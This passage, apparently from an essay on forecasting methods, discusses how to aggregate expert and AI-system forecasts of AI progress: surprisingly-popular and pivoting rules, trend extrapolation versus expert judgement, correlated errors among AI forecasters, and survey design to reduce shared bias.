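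Prelec and his colleagues tested the rule on subjects including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The rule works when the people with better evidence also know what everyone else believes, but it fails when a mistaken minority knows this. For example, if 10% of a group say the Moon landings were faked, and the group expected only 5% to say so, the rule selects the conspiracy theory. There may be no informed minority on the date of HLMI, in which case the rule would not help.

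Asa Palley and Jack Soll extended the idea to numerical estimates in 2019 with a method called pivoting. Suppose that HLMI will arrive in 2032, but a report that everyone has read points to 2052. Respondents also have private evidence that points to 2032 on average, and they all give it the same weight as the report. The average answer is then 2042.

The organiser then asks respondents to predict the group's average. They know that everyone has read the report, but they haven't seen each other's private evidence, so each assumes that the others' evidence points to their own best estimate. The average prediction is 2047, halfway between 2052 and 2042. The group's actual average, 2042, is five years earlier than predicted, which suggests that the shared report has too much influence. The simplest form of pivoting moves the answer five years earlier, to 2037. An organiser who knew that respondents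 had given the two sources equal weight could move it ten years instead, to 2032.

Pivoting fails if the private evidence is biased on average, or if respondents guess badly about one another for some other reason. Caviola and Saad's figures for the chance of digital minds by 2040 provide a rough test. The last column shows the results of applying the simplest form of pivoting to them.

| Group | Actual median | Average guess of it | After pivoting |
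|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| Digital minds research | 50.5% | 42% | 59% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 35% | 33.2% | 36.8% |
| Forecasting | 15% | 30.4% | −0.4% |
| No specific expertise | 31.5% | 32% | 31% |

Pivoting gives the forecasters an impossible result and almost doubles the gap between them and the AI experts. It would have improved the AI experts' figure only if the best estimate is above 59%, and the forecasters' figure only if it is below about 7%. Both cannot be true, so pivoting made at least one group's figure worse. The groups were small, and Palley and Soll designed the method for averages, not medians, but the example shows how it can amplify a misunderstanding between colleagues.

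### Combining judgement with trends

Extrapolation replaces some of the experts' judgement with data, so it may avoid errors that come from their shared outlook. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. It compared actual costs in 2019 with forecasts that experts had made in earlier years and with extrapolations from the cost data available in those years.

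Some of the extrapolations used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and others used Moore's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage each year. The extrapolated ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, the central extrapolations were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

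But both approaches underestimated progress. In five of the six cases, the central forecasts were higher than the actual cost. Where both forecasts were too high, averaging them would have been more accurate than the experts but less accurate than the extrapolation. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that could not be predicted by extrapolating from earlier data.

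The comparison covers at most ten years and only six related technologies. If the forecast errors for these technologies had a correlation of 0.6, the six would count as 1.5 independent tests. The XPT's participants were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so these results don't show that experts are generally too pessimistic about energy technology. Also, the technologies with enough data for such a comparison may be the ones that succeeded.

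Batteries are an extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. The historical data fit Wright's law closely, with costs falling by 28% for each doubling of production.

Extrapolation can also give a range based on its past errors. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* extrapolated from solar costs in 1977–2009 and forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. It forecast 2 cents for 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

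Organisers can also ask experts for judgements they are better placed to make, and estimate the pace of progress from data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Analysts then project its costs using the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. When Sievert and colleagues tested the method on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. Wide ranges make overlap easier, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of central forecasts with actual costs would be.

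The organiser of an AI survey could show respondents a trend and ask why their forecasts depart from it. Both groups in the XPT expected growth in spending on AI training to fall far below its past rate. They may have had good reasons, but if asked, they would have had to state that assumption.

### AI systems as forecasters

New forecasters help most when their errors differ from those of the existing group. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10 years. Averaging their forecasts with those of an equally good forecaster reduces the standard deviation only to 9.7 years if the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them instead with those of a worse forecaster, whose errors have a standard deviation of 14 years but are uncorrelated with the first forecaster's, reduces it to 8.6 years. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review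 of AI forecasting, also finds that a weaker but uncorrelated forecaster can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

AI systems now forecast accurately enough to be worth considering. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI bots competes with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a difference between the teams that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

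Results from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had last given forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and says AI systems have not matched superforecasters in its client work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

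The AI systems can be as accurate as people and still make errors that are correlated with people's. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that stays close to the price repeats the human crowd's forecast, including its errors.

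AI systems also make similar errors to one another. In Spiro's test, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of that correlation comes from surprising outcomes, which affect every forecaster's error alike, rather than from the models' reasoning. Spiro also found that human forecasters before ChatGPT were too high or too low on much the same subjects as the models (r = 0.87). The models may have learned these biases from human writing, though the comparison used only five subject areas.

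For forecasts of scientific progress, a tendency towards late dates would matter most. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular advances would become public, drawing on 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026. All six gave dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. The newest model, GPT-5.4, had a median error of 6.5 months.

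The test's design exaggerates this tendency. It covered only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it excluded any that took longer than the models would have predicted. A forecast could also be many years too late but only slightly too early. One forward-looking question avoids part of this problem. In April 2026, the best score on a computer-use benchmark was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Every model gave a date later than May, when Claude Opus 4.8 reached it. If AI systems share human experts' tendency to date advances too late, adding them to a panel will not produce bracketing.

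Choosing varied AI systems helps more than adding many of them. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because other models made similar predictions. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

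In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Metaculus had seen the same pattern in the spring, when results worsened once the team grew beyond ten bots. The extra bots were less accurate, and any variety they added did not make up for it.

Mixed groups of people and AI models are more promising. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, who tested groups of 2 to 16. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI models, because the models were individually more accurate and the people more varied.

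*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a model predicts whether human forecasts will be too high or too low and adjusts its own forecast in the opposite direction. This could deliberately create bracketing. But if the model predicts the direction of the human error incorrectly, the adjustment adds to the error.

### What to do before collecting answers

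Survey organisers can prevent some shared errors and measure others through the design of the survey. They should write several versions of the main question and randomly assign one to each respondent. Publishing the results for each version separately shows readers how much the wording affects the answers, which a single combined date would hide.

Organisers should also ask respondents for their main reasons and the published estimates they relied on. If half the respondents started from the same report, a later reader can check how the forecast changes when those respondents are excluded, and can reconsider the forecast if the report turns out to be wrong. Recording the date of each answer also helps, since OpenAI's o3 announcement moved forecasts sharply during AI Digest's survey. Organisers should check that any starting figures in the questionnaire are current.

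Organisers can measure bias with questions that resolve within a few years, but the questions should cover different subjects. Fifty questions about language models, with errors correlated at 0.6, count as 1.6 independent questions. Ten questions in each of five unrelated areas, with the same correlation within each area, count as 7.8. Organisers could choose areas such as mathematics, robotics, chip production, business adoption and public opinion, though a general AI boom would still link them somewhat. They should state in advance how they will use the results to correct the long-range forecasts, so that they cannot choose a correction that produces the date they prefer.

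Sarma and colleagues recommend including econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who might question assumptions that AI researchers share. Organisers should choose people from each field by a published rule, such as a random draw from authors at named conferences, and report each field's answers separately. Otherwise the overall figure will depend on how many people they happened to invite from each field.

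A stated rule also lets organisers study the people who decline, by offering a small random sample of them more money or a shorter questionnaire. Suppose 15% of those invited reply at first and give a certain outcome a 9% chance on average. If nearly everyone in the follow-up sample then answers, and their average is 5%, the estimate for the whole group is 0.15 × 9% + 0.85 × 5%, or 5.6%. A hundred answers from the follow-up sample would correct the average more than several thousand extra replies from people like those who had already answered.
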